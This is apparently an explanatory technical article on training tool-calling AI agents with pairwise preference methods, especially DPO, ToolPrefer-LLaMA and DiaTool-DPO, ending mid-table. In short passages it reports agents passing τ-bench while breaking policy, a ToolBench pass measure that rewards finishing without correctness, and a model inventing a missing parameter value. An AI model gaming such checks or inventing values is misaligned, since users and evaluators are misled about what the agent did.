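# Training tool-using AI agents from pairwise preference data

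## How preference training works, and what a tool call changes

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons. Each training example holds one input and two outputs, with a label that marks one output as better, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one. Researchers developed the technique for written answers such as summaries and chat replies. Since 2024 they have adapted it to agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools and continue from the results. An agent's output is often a structured function call. A program can parse such a call, run it and compare it with another call field by field, which is hard to do with a paragraph of advice. Most published experiments use open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to the much larger models behind commercial agents.

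### A tool call, from request to next decision

Take an invented travel assistant with a single tool, a function that searches for flights. The developer declares the tool in a schema, a machine-readable description of its name, its parameters, and the types and values that those parameters accept. Here the name is `search_flights` and there are three parameters: `origin` and `destination`, each a three-letter airport code, and `date`, in the order year, month, day. The model receives this schema along with its instructions and the conversation so far. A user writes that she wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 April 2027, and the model generates this:

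```
search_flights(origin="LIS", destination="OSL", date="2027-04-03")
```

Software outside the model recognises the text as a tool call, runs the search and appends the result to the conversation. The result might be a direct flight for 240 euros and a cheaper one with a change in Frankfurt. The model must then choose whether to report both flights, ask the user if she minds changing planes, or search the next day as well. Everything the model sees at that point (instructions, tool list, conversation and earlier results) is called the state, and the whole attempt from request to final answer is called a trajectory.

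*PACT* (2026), a paper on training agents over several turns, writes a trajectory with $T$ tool calls as

$$\tau = (u_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, u_T, a_T, o_T, y)$$

where $u$ is a piece of reasoning, $a$ a tool call, $o$ the result that comes back and $y$ the final answer. The model generates the reasoning, the calls and the answer. The environment supplies the results, and the model uses them only as context. This split between what the model writes and what it merely reads has consequences for the training loss.

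### Learning from demonstrations alone

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrated outputs. For an input $x$ and a demonstrated output made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ (a token is a word or a fragment of one), SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to each token after the ones before it.

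Suppose the demonstration is the flight search above, and a rival call is identical except that it swaps the day and month, giving the date as `2027-03-04`. The rival call fits the schema, runs without an error and returns real flights, but for a date a month too early. The SFT loss has no term for this call. Suppose one model gives the correct call a probability of 0.6 and the wrong date the remaining 0.4, while another also gives the correct call 0.6 but spreads the other 0.4 over thousands of malformed strings. Both have a loss of $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51, although the first books people onto the wrong flight far more often. Raising the probability of the correct call does lower the total probability of everything else, but the loss doesn't direct that reduction at the model's most likely mistake, and no term compares the correct call with a plausible wrong one.

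In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize earlier work for collecting searches full of failed attempts but training only on the successful paths, which discards anything a model could learn from the failures. They also argue that a model trained to copy an expert explores too little of the environment and can end up with a poor strategy.

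SFT can still be effective. *FinTrace* (2026), a study of agents that answer financial questions with a large set of data tools, asserts that SFT alone does not teach a model to tell effective trajectories from ineffective ones, and adds a preference stage after it. Yet SFT produced nearly all of the improvement in tool selection. On a scale from 0 to 1, an 8-billion-parameter model's tool-selection score rose from 0.22 to 0.58 after SFT, then slipped to 0.56 after preference training. A 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.60 after SFT and to 0.64 after preference training. Preference training mattered more for the final answers, which it improved for the larger model and made slightly worse for the smaller one.

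### From preferences to a loss

The preference stage in that study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used in most of the work on tool calls. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to simplify an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with high reward. DPO aims for the same optimum with a single loss and no separate reward model.

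It begins with an assumption about where preferences come from. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supposes that every output $y$ for an input $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends on the difference:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

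Two outputs with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, while an output with a reward 2 higher than the other's is preferred about 88% of the time. The derivation later uses the fact that adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Next comes the goal of training, which is to earn high reward without straying too far from where the model started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

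Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that developers usually take after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that difference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward model is reliable only near the kind of output it was trained on, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

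This objective has an exact solution. The KL term is the expected value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the task of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

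and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with reward, and rescale. The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every output the model could conceivably produce.

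The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both outputs in a pair answer the same input, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference. The troublesome constant cancels and the reward model goes with it. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-probability of an output under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, so that $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ stands in for the reward. The loss for one pair is

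$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\Big)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity inside the large brackets is the implicit reward margin. It grows when the chosen output gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the starting line.

For example, suppose the chosen output is the flight search with the right date, the rejected output is the one with the day and month swapped, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose also that the log-probabilities partway through training are as follows.

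| | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen call | −2.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Rejected call | −2.8 | −3.0 | −0.2 |

The margin is $0.1 \times (0.5 - (-0.2)) = 0.07$. Since $\sigma(0.07)$ is about 0.5175, the loss is about 0.659. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The odds of the correct call against the wrong one have since doubled, from about 1.35:1 to 2.72:1, but the loss has barely changed because a small $\beta$ turns a large shift in probability into a small margin.

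Each update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen output and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Pairs the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Because the loss constrains only the difference between the two outputs, the margin can grow while the chosen output loses probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is a particular worry when the two calls are nearly identical. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open implementation, notes that DPO typically works more by suppressing rejected outputs than by promoting chosen ones.

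Projects use very different values of $\beta$. OpenAI lets customers set it anywhere from 0 to 2, and OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes high values as conservative, meaning that the model stays closer to its previous behaviour. (The company is closing its fine-tuning platform, and remaining customers can start jobs only until 6 January 2027.) Chen and colleagues used 0.5 for tool calls. With that value, the same probabilities would give the pair in the table a margin of 0.35 and a loss of 0.533. Margins from training runs with different $\beta$ are therefore not comparable, and even within one run a margin is hard to interpret.

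Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference model because public preference data usually consists of outputs sampled from such a model. When no SFT model is available, they first train one on only the chosen outputs. OpenAI also recommends SFT on some of the preferred outputs before DPO. Hugging Face's implementation uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference unless the user supplies another.

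Bradley-Terry assumes noisy judges, who sometimes prefer the worse output. That assumption fits tool calls poorly when a program does the judging, because a program that checks a date ranks the correct call first every time. No finite difference in reward gives a win probability of exactly 1, so on such pairs the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it gets. The length of training and the learning rate then do much of what the KL penalty does in the derivation, which is to keep the policy close to the reference model.

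### What is different about a tool call

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, and reinforcement learning for tasks with measurable feedback. By that advice, reinforcement learning suits a flight search better, because the date can be checked. The reasons to use preference pairs anyway are mostly practical. DPO learns from a fixed file of comparisons, so nobody has to run the tools or sample new attempts from the model during training. The same checks that would supply a reward can also label the pairs without a human judge.

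Those checks need to do more than compare strings, because two calls can list their arguments in a different order, or differ in spacing, and still do the same thing. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the most widely used benchmark of tool calls, therefore parses each call into a syntax tree, which represents the call's structure. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the comparison allows reordered arguments and different formatting but is strict about types, so a number in quotation marks fails where the schema requires a plain number.

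One wrong token can make a tool call useless, whereas a reader can overlook a clumsy word in an essay. For example, one wrong digit in a date sends the search to another month. The two flight searches are identical up to the first digit that differs. Each model gives those shared tokens the same probability in both calls, so they cancel out of the margin, and DPO learns only from the few tokens from that digit onward.

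Several calls may also be right. If the user can travel on Friday or Saturday, an agent may search either day first. A dataset that labels one of these searches as rejected teaches an arbitrary distinction and makes a good call less likely. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem at the level of whole tasks by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in, so an agent can phrase its messages and look things up in any way. They acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it breaks the shop's policy by returning a customer's order without asking for confirmation.

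Actions also change what is possible afterwards. Booking a flight changes the world in a way that searching for one does not. In the retail half of τ-bench, an agent can modify a pending order only once, so a hasty first modification prevents the agent from making the correct one. The quality of a call therefore depends partly on what happens later, which a judge who looks only at the call may miss.

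Then there is the text in a trajectory that the model did not write. SFT on the raw transcript would train the model to predict ticket prices, which at best wastes effort and at worst encourages it to invent results instead of waiting for them. The remedy is masking. *FinTrace* gives each token a weight $z_j$, which is 0 for tokens in a tool's response and 1 for the rest, and computes

$$\sum_j z_j \log \pi_\theta(\tau_j \mid x, \tau_{<j})$$

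in both its SFT and DPO losses. The results stay in the context, so the model can still read them, but they contribute nothing to the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, describes this as typical practice.

For DPO, masking also follows from the mathematics. The probability that an airline's server returns a certain price after a given call is the same whichever model made the call, so it cancels from the ratio between the trained model and the reference model. The probability that each language model assigns to the price does not cancel, so without masking, a long table of flights could outweigh the few tokens that express the agent's decision. User messages should be masked for the same reason. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and its replies vary from run to run for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill.

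Attempts also differ in length. The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, so an attempt with seven calls contributes more terms than one with two, and length alone can change the margin unless the method corrects for it. In *FinTrace*, the untrained model made about two calls per question, while the trained models made five to seven.

Finally, not calling a tool is also an action. If the user leaves out the date, the model should ask for it. If she wants a train, no available tool fits, and if she asks which country Oslo is in, the model can just answer. A dataset made up only of good and bad calls contains no such cases of abstention. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a separate benchmark, When2Call, which tests whether a model can decide between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and using no tool.

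### Pairs of steps and pairs of attempts

In question answering, a preference pair consists of two answers, but an agent's work can be divided in more than one way, so it is less obvious what to compare.

A step-level pair contains two single actions taken from the same state. Given the request for 3 April, the right search is chosen and the one with the swapped date is rejected. This fits the derivation of DPO because the input is identical for both actions, and it puts the signal on the step where the mistake happened. Labeling is easy for a malformed call or a wrong date. It is harder when the search has returned two flights and the agent could either ask about the change in Frankfurt or check the next day's prices, because a person or some procedure has to judge each action before its consequences are known.

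A trajectory-level pair contains two whole attempts at the same task, each with its own calls and results. These pairs are easier to label, since one attempt may have ended in a correct booking and the other without one. But the label is less precise because it applies to the whole attempt. If the failed attempt began with a flawless search, worded differently from the one in the successful attempt, and went wrong five calls later, training makes that search less likely along with the error. The derivation also assumes that the model chooses its entire output, while a trajectory includes tool results that the model could not choose.

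Chen and colleagues considered pairing both whole paths and single steps, and built their dataset from steps. They argue that pairs of whole paths may teach a model only to separate right from wrong final responses, which would generalise poorly to new instructions and tools, and that an agent chooses its calls one at a time anyway. *FinTrace* paired whole attempts instead. Its chosen attempts came from much stronger models, its rejected attempts came from the SFT model's own runs on the same questions, and a rubric was used to confirm that the chosen attempt was better. Results were mixed, with a gain at 32 billion parameters and a slight loss at 8 billion. They do not show which kind of pair works better, because the study had no step-level version to compare with.

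Software also limits the choice. OpenAI's service accepts only pairs whose outputs are the assistant's last message, which in effect restricts it to step-level pairs. Hugging Face's library can handle both kinds of pair because it allows tool calls and tool results inside the chosen and rejected outputs. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* describes the layout, which consists of a prompt, a chosen continuation, a rejected continuation and a list of the available tools, each with a schema much like the one for `search_flights`.

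### The online alternative and the common benchmarks

The main alternative to DPO for agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It is an online method, meaning the model produces new attempts during training. For each task, GRPO samples a group of attempts, scores them, and makes each more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* samples 16 outputs per prompt and scores them with simple rules for accuracy and format. GRPO needs no preference pairs, but training an agent with it requires working or simulated tools throughout.

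BFCL, one of three benchmarks that come up often in this field, tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in its arguments correctly, including cases that need several calls at once and cases where the model should abstain. According to the project's page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the first version covered single-turn calls, the second added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, the third added tasks with several turns, and the fourth added web search and memory. A BFCL score therefore means little without the version number. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, reported that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls, while memory and long tasks remained hard.

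ToolBench is both a training set and a test. It contains 16,464 real web APIs in 49 categories, along with instructions that ChatGPT wrote. Its demonstrations are structured as search trees, in which the model backs up and tries another branch when a sequence of calls fails. Because live services change or disappear, a later variant, StableToolBench, simulates the APIs, according to *TinyLLM* (2025).

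τ-bench puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline, with a simulated customer, a database and a written policy. Besides the ordinary success rate it reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate tries at the same task. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer can use tools as well, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Frontier models now routinely pass 80% on all three domains, according to Sierra, the company that created the benchmark. Sierra has also corrected many of the original tasks, so an old score and a new one do not always refer to quite the same test.

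## ToolPrefer-LLaMA: step pairs from search trees

In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained ToolPrefer-LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model and an early example of DPO applied to tool calls. Its preference pairs took little work to make because they came from failed attempts that ToolBench already contained.

### The branches that earlier training ignored

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) produced ToolBench's demonstrations by having ChatGPT work through each instruction with real web APIs, one call at a time. ChatGPT could also call one function to submit a final answer and another to give up. When it gave up, the search returned to an earlier point, where a prompt listed the calls already tried and told ChatGPT to produce a different one. This depth-first search followed each branch to its end before trying the next, and stopped at the first valid solution. With this search, ChatGPT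 passed 63.8% of test instructions, compared with 35.3% for a single chain of calls and 44.5% for repeated chains at the same total cost.

Qin and colleagues trained their model, ToolLLaMA, on only the successful path from each search. Chen and colleagues also used the discarded paths. They illustrate the method with the tree below, where 0 is the starting point and the other numbers are steps, numbered in the order of the search.

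```
0
├── 1 ── 2                      failed
├── 3
│   ├── 4 ── 5 ── 6             failed
│   └── 7 ── 8                  failed
└── 9
    ├── 10 ── 11                failed
    └── 12 ── 13 ── 14 ── 15    final answer
```

The successful path is 0, 9, 12, 13, 14, 15. At each fork along this path, Chen and colleagues paired the step on the path with each alternative. The first fork gives two pairs, with step 9 chosen over steps 1 and 3. The fork after step 9 gives one, with step 12 chosen over step 10. Steps 13 to 15 had no alternatives, so they produce no pairs. The fork below step 3 also produces none because both of its branches failed, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

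Each pair contains the tool descriptions, the user's request, the history up to the fork and the two competing steps. In one example from the dataset, a user asks for the details, reviews and offers for an Amazon product, and the agent has already fetched the details and reviews. The chosen step fetches the offers, while the rejected step fetches the details again with the same product number. Chen and colleagues deleted the prompts that told ChatGPT to try something different, since the trained model shouldn't see hints about earlier branches.

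### Why not compare whole paths?

The same tree could supply trajectory-level pairs by matching the successful path with each of the four failed ones. Chen and colleagues expected such pairs to generalise poorly and to fit badly with tree search, which their model also uses at test time. The pairs would also penalise step 3 twice, because two of the failed paths run through it, even though nothing shows that it caused either failure.

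These arguments are sensible, but Chen and colleagues report no experiment that tests them. Their appendices cover training set size, a second measure of success and a case study, but no model trained on path pairs.

A later comparison suggests that the choice between step-level and trajectory-level pairs may matter less than Chen and colleagues thought. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with an established method of each kind and tested them on household tasks, online shopping and database queries. At 7 billion parameters, the step-level method averaged 63.8 and the trajectory-level method 63.5, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. At 1.5 billion, the scores were 55.5 and 55.4. Combining both kinds of pair with a third, which compared short groups of actions, gave the best results, reaching 67.3 at the larger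 size. The comparison doesn't directly test the argument about ToolBench, because the tasks did not involve large collections of APIs and the step-level method compared everything that followed a decision, whereas Chen and colleagues compared only the decision itself.

### Training and results

The ToolPreference dataset contains 69,393 pairs from 42,192 ToolBench trees with usable forks. Chen and colleagues used only 8,202 of these pairs. They first trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, for two passes over 11,142 demonstrations, then ran one pass of DPO with $\beta$ at 0.5. The DPO stage took about three hours on eight A100 GPUs.

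Chen and colleagues used so few pairs because more data seemed to hurt performance. In small trials of 16 combinations of dataset sizes, models trained on some of the larger sets did worse on the tasks that demand the most generalisation. With 44,412 demonstrations and 41,226 pairs, the pass rate on instructions that mix tools from different categories fell to 0.36, compared with 0.61 for the final model. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting, but mislabeled pairs could also be the cause. The trials cannot separate the two explanations because they varied the amounts of both kinds of data together.

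The main test used 1,100 instructions in six groups, and every model could search a tree of up to 200 actions. The pass rate is the share of instructions for which the model produced an acceptable final answer. The win rate is how often ChatGPT preferred the model's solution to one that ChatGPT itself had found with the same kind of search. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other base models of similar size.

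| Base model | Pass rate, SFT → DPO | Win rate, SFT → DPO | Search steps, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.53 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 32.06 → 22.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 27.22 → 22.39 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 35.68 → 24.40 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 22.46 → 14.97 |

The consistency across four models is the best evidence in the paper, but the gains are uneven. With LLaMA-2, the pass rate rose from 0.35 to 0.61 on the instructions that mix tool categories, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 in another group. The average weights all six groups equally, although the mixed-category group has 100 instructions and the others have 200 each. If every instruction counts equally, the improvement is about 11 points rather than 12.

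The reduction in search steps fits how the pairs were made. A model that learns to prefer step 9 over steps 1 and 3 can take the branch that worked without first exploring eight dead-end steps. But the averages include only searches that ended with a call to one of the two stopping functions, so each model's figure may cover a somewhat different set of tasks.

The comparison also lacks a control. Only the DPO model received extra training on steps from forks. A third model, trained by SFT on just the chosen steps from the same pairs, would have shown how much of the gain came from the rejected steps.

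### A final answer need not be correct

In these results, an attempt passed if it ended with the final-answer function and the answer contained no words from a list that included "sorry" and "apologize". Nothing checked whether the answer was right. A model could therefore raise its pass rate by giving up less often, even if its answers didn't improve.

In the case study, a user organising a film festival asks for award-winning videos from Vimeo, a list of people to invite as judges and a streaming link for a YouTube video. The Vimeo tools were down. The SFT model tried them repeatedly along eight branches, never called the YouTube tool and gave up. The DPO model failed with two Vimeo tools, then switched to YouTube and submitted the link. This is more useful than nothing, but it fulfils only one of the three requests.

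Chen and colleagues observed that their model tends to attempt a partial answer where ToolLLaMA would abandon the task. The preference pairs may have encouraged this persistence. Every chosen step lies on a path to a final answer, so giving up can appear only among the rejected steps.

Their Appendix B.1 applies a stricter measure, from a later version of ToolBench. A GPT model judges whether the final answer resolves the request. If it doesn't, the attempt still passes when the judge decides that the available tools could not have solved the task. The DPO model remained ahead, but by less:

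| Judge | ToolLLaMA | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-16k | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The 12-point gain over SFT shrinks to 7 points with one judge and 3 with the other. With 1,100 instructions, the standard error of the difference between two pass rates is roughly 2 points, so the 3-point gain is weak evidence. The change of measure may not explain the whole drop, because Chen and colleagues also reran all the models for this test. Limits on their API accounts (some tools allowed five calls a month) left fewer valid tasks, particularly among the complex ones where their model had done best. The two judges disagreed mainly about which tasks were solvable.

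That problem goes beyond this paper. *StableToolBench* (2024) used three language models to screen ToolBench's test instructions, and only 765 qualified as solvable. Scores for ToolLLaMA with tree search vary widely as a result. Qin and colleagues reported a pass rate of 66.7%, while Chen and colleagues calculated 49% from answers in ToolBench's public repository. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) reports 8.2% on solvable tasks, using ToolBench's official replication data. The scores have some value for comparing models within the same test, but mean very little as absolute numbers.

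### An abandoned branch may have started well

The method assumes that if a branch failed, its first step was worse than the step that eventually led to an answer. That is often reasonable, as with the repeated Amazon call. But a branch can also fail for reasons unrelated to its first step. The mistake may come several calls later, a web service may be down, or ChatGPT may give up too soon. If a user wants both reviews and offers, either can come first, but if a search starts with the reviews and later fails, the method will mark a good call as rejected.

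The search order adds a bias. Because the search stops at the first success, the chosen step is always the last one tried at its fork. Suppose call A leads to an answer 70% of the time and call B 50% of the time, ChatGPT tries A first, and each call gets one continuation. A fails in 30% of searches, and B then succeeds in half of those, so 15% of searches produce a pair that wrongly labels B as better. No search produces the correct label, because a search that succeeds with A never tries B. The correct label can arise only when ChatGPT tries the worse call first.

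Qin and colleagues considered having a model rank the alternatives at each fork, but dropped the idea because the highest-ranked step was usually the one ChatGPT had generated first. This is a reason to doubt that nearly all of the labels are right. We can't tell from it how many are wrong, because the finding concerns forks in general, and first steps that went on to fail are probably worse than average.

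The chosen steps also have flaws. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to check ToolBench's training data and flagged errors in 74.4% of the call sequences. Wrong, missing or invented parameter values affected 47.9% of the sequences, and unnecessary calls affected 45.1%. After adjusting for ChatGPT's accuracy on 50 hand-labeled examples, roughly two-thirds of the sequences still contain an error. A flawed step can be better than the rejected one, so such pairs aren't necessarily mislabeled. But when the chosen call contains an invented parameter value, DPO reinforces that value along with whatever made the call preferable.

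Since all four models improved, the labels probably carry a useful signal on average. It is harder to tell how much of that signal concerns correct calls and how much concerns simply reaching an answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the trees, and suggest inserting deliberately poor branches at selected forks, which would at least provide wrong calls whose faults are known.

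### What later projects changed

Several later projects still compared actions at a fork in the search tree but no longer relied on the fork alone to decide which action was better. *TreeCUA* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, also draws its pairs, about 16,000 of them, from the branches of a tree. It discards any pair whose preferred action failed a separate check of that step. This filters out bad preferred actions, but a good action can still be labeled as rejected.

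Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, built preference pairs without search trees. Tang ran a 9-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, matched successful and failed attempts at the same task, and located the point where their actions diverged. Tang then used the benchmark's annotations of correct actions to help filter the pairs, for example by removing some whose rejected action was correct, which left only 161. DPO on these pairs raised the average reward slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355. The training attempts came from the same benchmark tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show whether the method helps on new tasks. This filtering also requires annotations that most collections of agent runs lack.

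Another option is to run the competing actions from the same saved state and compare the results, as *Davinci-Tool* (2026) does. This addresses the weakness in ToolPreference more directly, but it requires an environment that can be restored and run repeatedly.

Other methods don't use fixed preference pairs. *StepTool* (2024) rewards each step for a correct call and for its contribution to the task, then trains the model by reinforcement learning. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses tree search during online training and mathematically relates its objective to step-level DPO.

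## DiaTool-DPO: dialogues of unequal length and a fixed margin

When DPO compares whole attempts, length alone can change the margin, because the log-ratios (the changes in log-probability since the reference model) add up over all the agent's turns. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every turn by $r$. A chosen attempt with three turns then totals $3r$ and a rejected attempt with two turns totals $2r$, so the chosen attempt leads by $r$ even though the model has learned nothing about which attempt is better. If training has instead lowered each turn's log-probability by $r$, the longer attempt trails by $r$. Either gap distorts training, because DPO gives smaller updates to pairs that already have a large margin.

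DiaTool-DPO, which researchers at the South Korean internet company Kakao published in 2025, is meant to correct this in dialogues where an agent may have to ask for missing details before calling a tool. Its loss builds on two methods from 2024.

### Two forerunners, ETO and DMPO

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They trained Llama-2-7B on expert attempts at simulated online shopping, school science experiments and household chores. The agent then tried each training task once. If its reward differed from the expert's, the better attempt became the chosen one, and they applied the ordinary DPO loss to the whole pair. The average reward rose from 53.0 after SFT to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations of the science tasks, and by between 4 and 9 points on the other test sets.

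Song and colleagues also tried step-level pairs on the shopping tasks. With the same settings, the average reward fell from 63.1 to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ brought it back to 62.8, compared with 67.4 for whole attempts. They suspect that their step labels were inaccurate, because they judged each action only by the final reward, so this result may be weak evidence against the step-level pairs that Chen and colleagues preferred.

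Expert attempts at the science tasks take 14 turns on average, but failed attempts can run longer because the agent repeats itself. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of failed attempts affects training. They sorted failed science attempts into three groups by length, each with the same number of pairs, and trained Mistral-7B separately on each group. As the rejected attempts got longer, performance fell rapidly with DPO but much less with their own loss, DMPO.

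DMPO starts from a gap in the theory. In ordinary DPO, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels because both outputs answer the same input. In a dialogue, each turn has its own state and so its own constant, and two attempts pass through different states once they diverge. Shi and colleagues therefore changed the KL penalty. Instead of comparing the model's choices in each state with those of the reference model, DMPO compares how often the two models would reach each combination of state and action. This leaves a single constant for all states, but a longer attempt still collects it more times. Dividing each attempt's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights makes the constant cancel. In the resulting loss, turn $t$ of an attempt with $T$ turns, counting from zero, has the weight

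$$\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Early turns weigh more, and a small $\gamma$ makes the weights fall off quickly.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise this objective when the environment responds to the agent, and call theirs "a good approximation". The environment decides which states follow, so the ideal mix of states and actions may be impossible for any agent to reach. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, object that the derivation applies the discount twice and that the normalisation lacks a rigorous proof. DMPO also keeps some of the original length effect. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, its weights add up to 1.57 over three turns and 1.33 over two, so equal log-ratios still produce a gap between dialogues of different lengths.

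DMPO's gains over ETO were modest. When Shi and colleagues removed failed attempts full of repetition or meaningless text, DMPO raised the average reward from 0.698 to 0.701 on shopping tasks and from 0.611 to 0.617 on unfamiliar science tasks. The gain on familiar science tasks was larger, from 0.685 to 0.724.

Ma and colleagues avoid the normalisation by cutting segments with equal numbers of turns from a good and a bad conversation. When agents trained this way talked to copies of themselves in simulated negotiations and other social tasks, they scored 8.56 out of 10 for achieving their goals, compared with 8.29 for ETO and 8.28 for DMPO. Equal length may not explain the higher score, because the method also resamples conversations from the point of the error and uses GPT-4o to select the relevant segment.

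### Pairing a request with the wrong dialogue

In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to stop agents from guessing missing values. In one example, a user asks for help converting dollars to euros but gives no amount, and a model trained only with SFT calls the converter with an invented amount of 1,000. After training with DiaTool-DPO, the model asks how much the user wants to convert. Researchers call a required parameter a "slot" and call asking the user for its value "slot-filling".

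Jung and colleagues describe a dialogue with five states:

1. Nothing has happened yet.
2. A tool fits the request, but required details are missing.
3. A tool fits and the details are complete.
4. The agent has made the call and is waiting for the result.
5. The result has arrived, and the agent can report it.

DiaTool-DPO uses the states to construct data, and no part of the model tracks them. The states yield three types of request, which the flight search from the introduction can illustrate.

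| Request | Correct path |
|---|---|
| Type 1: a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 April 2027 | 1 → 3 → 4 → 5 |
| Type 2: a flight from Lisbon to Oslo, with no date | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 |
| Type 3: a train, when the only tool searches for flights | 1 → 1 (the agent declines) |

If several details are missing, the agent may stay in state 2 for more than one turn.

Jung and colleagues built the pairs from an open dataset of tool-calling dialogues. They took dialogues in which the user supplies everything at once, then had GPT-4 Turbo remove details from the opening request and add the questions and answers needed to recover them. They also deleted the right tool from the list to turn the same request into one that the agent should decline. For each request, the chosen example was its own dialogue and the rejected example was a dialogue of the wrong kind. For example, if a request lacked a date,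 the agent in the rejected dialogue might search immediately.

This produced 16,794 pairs, which teach four lessons.

| Lesson | Chosen dialogue | Rejected dialogue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask for details the user gave | Calls at once | Asks first | 5,181 |
| Don't invent missing details | Asks for all of them, then calls | Calls at once or asks too little | 5,181 |
| Don't decline when a tool fits | Calls, after asking if necessary | Declines | 5,303 |
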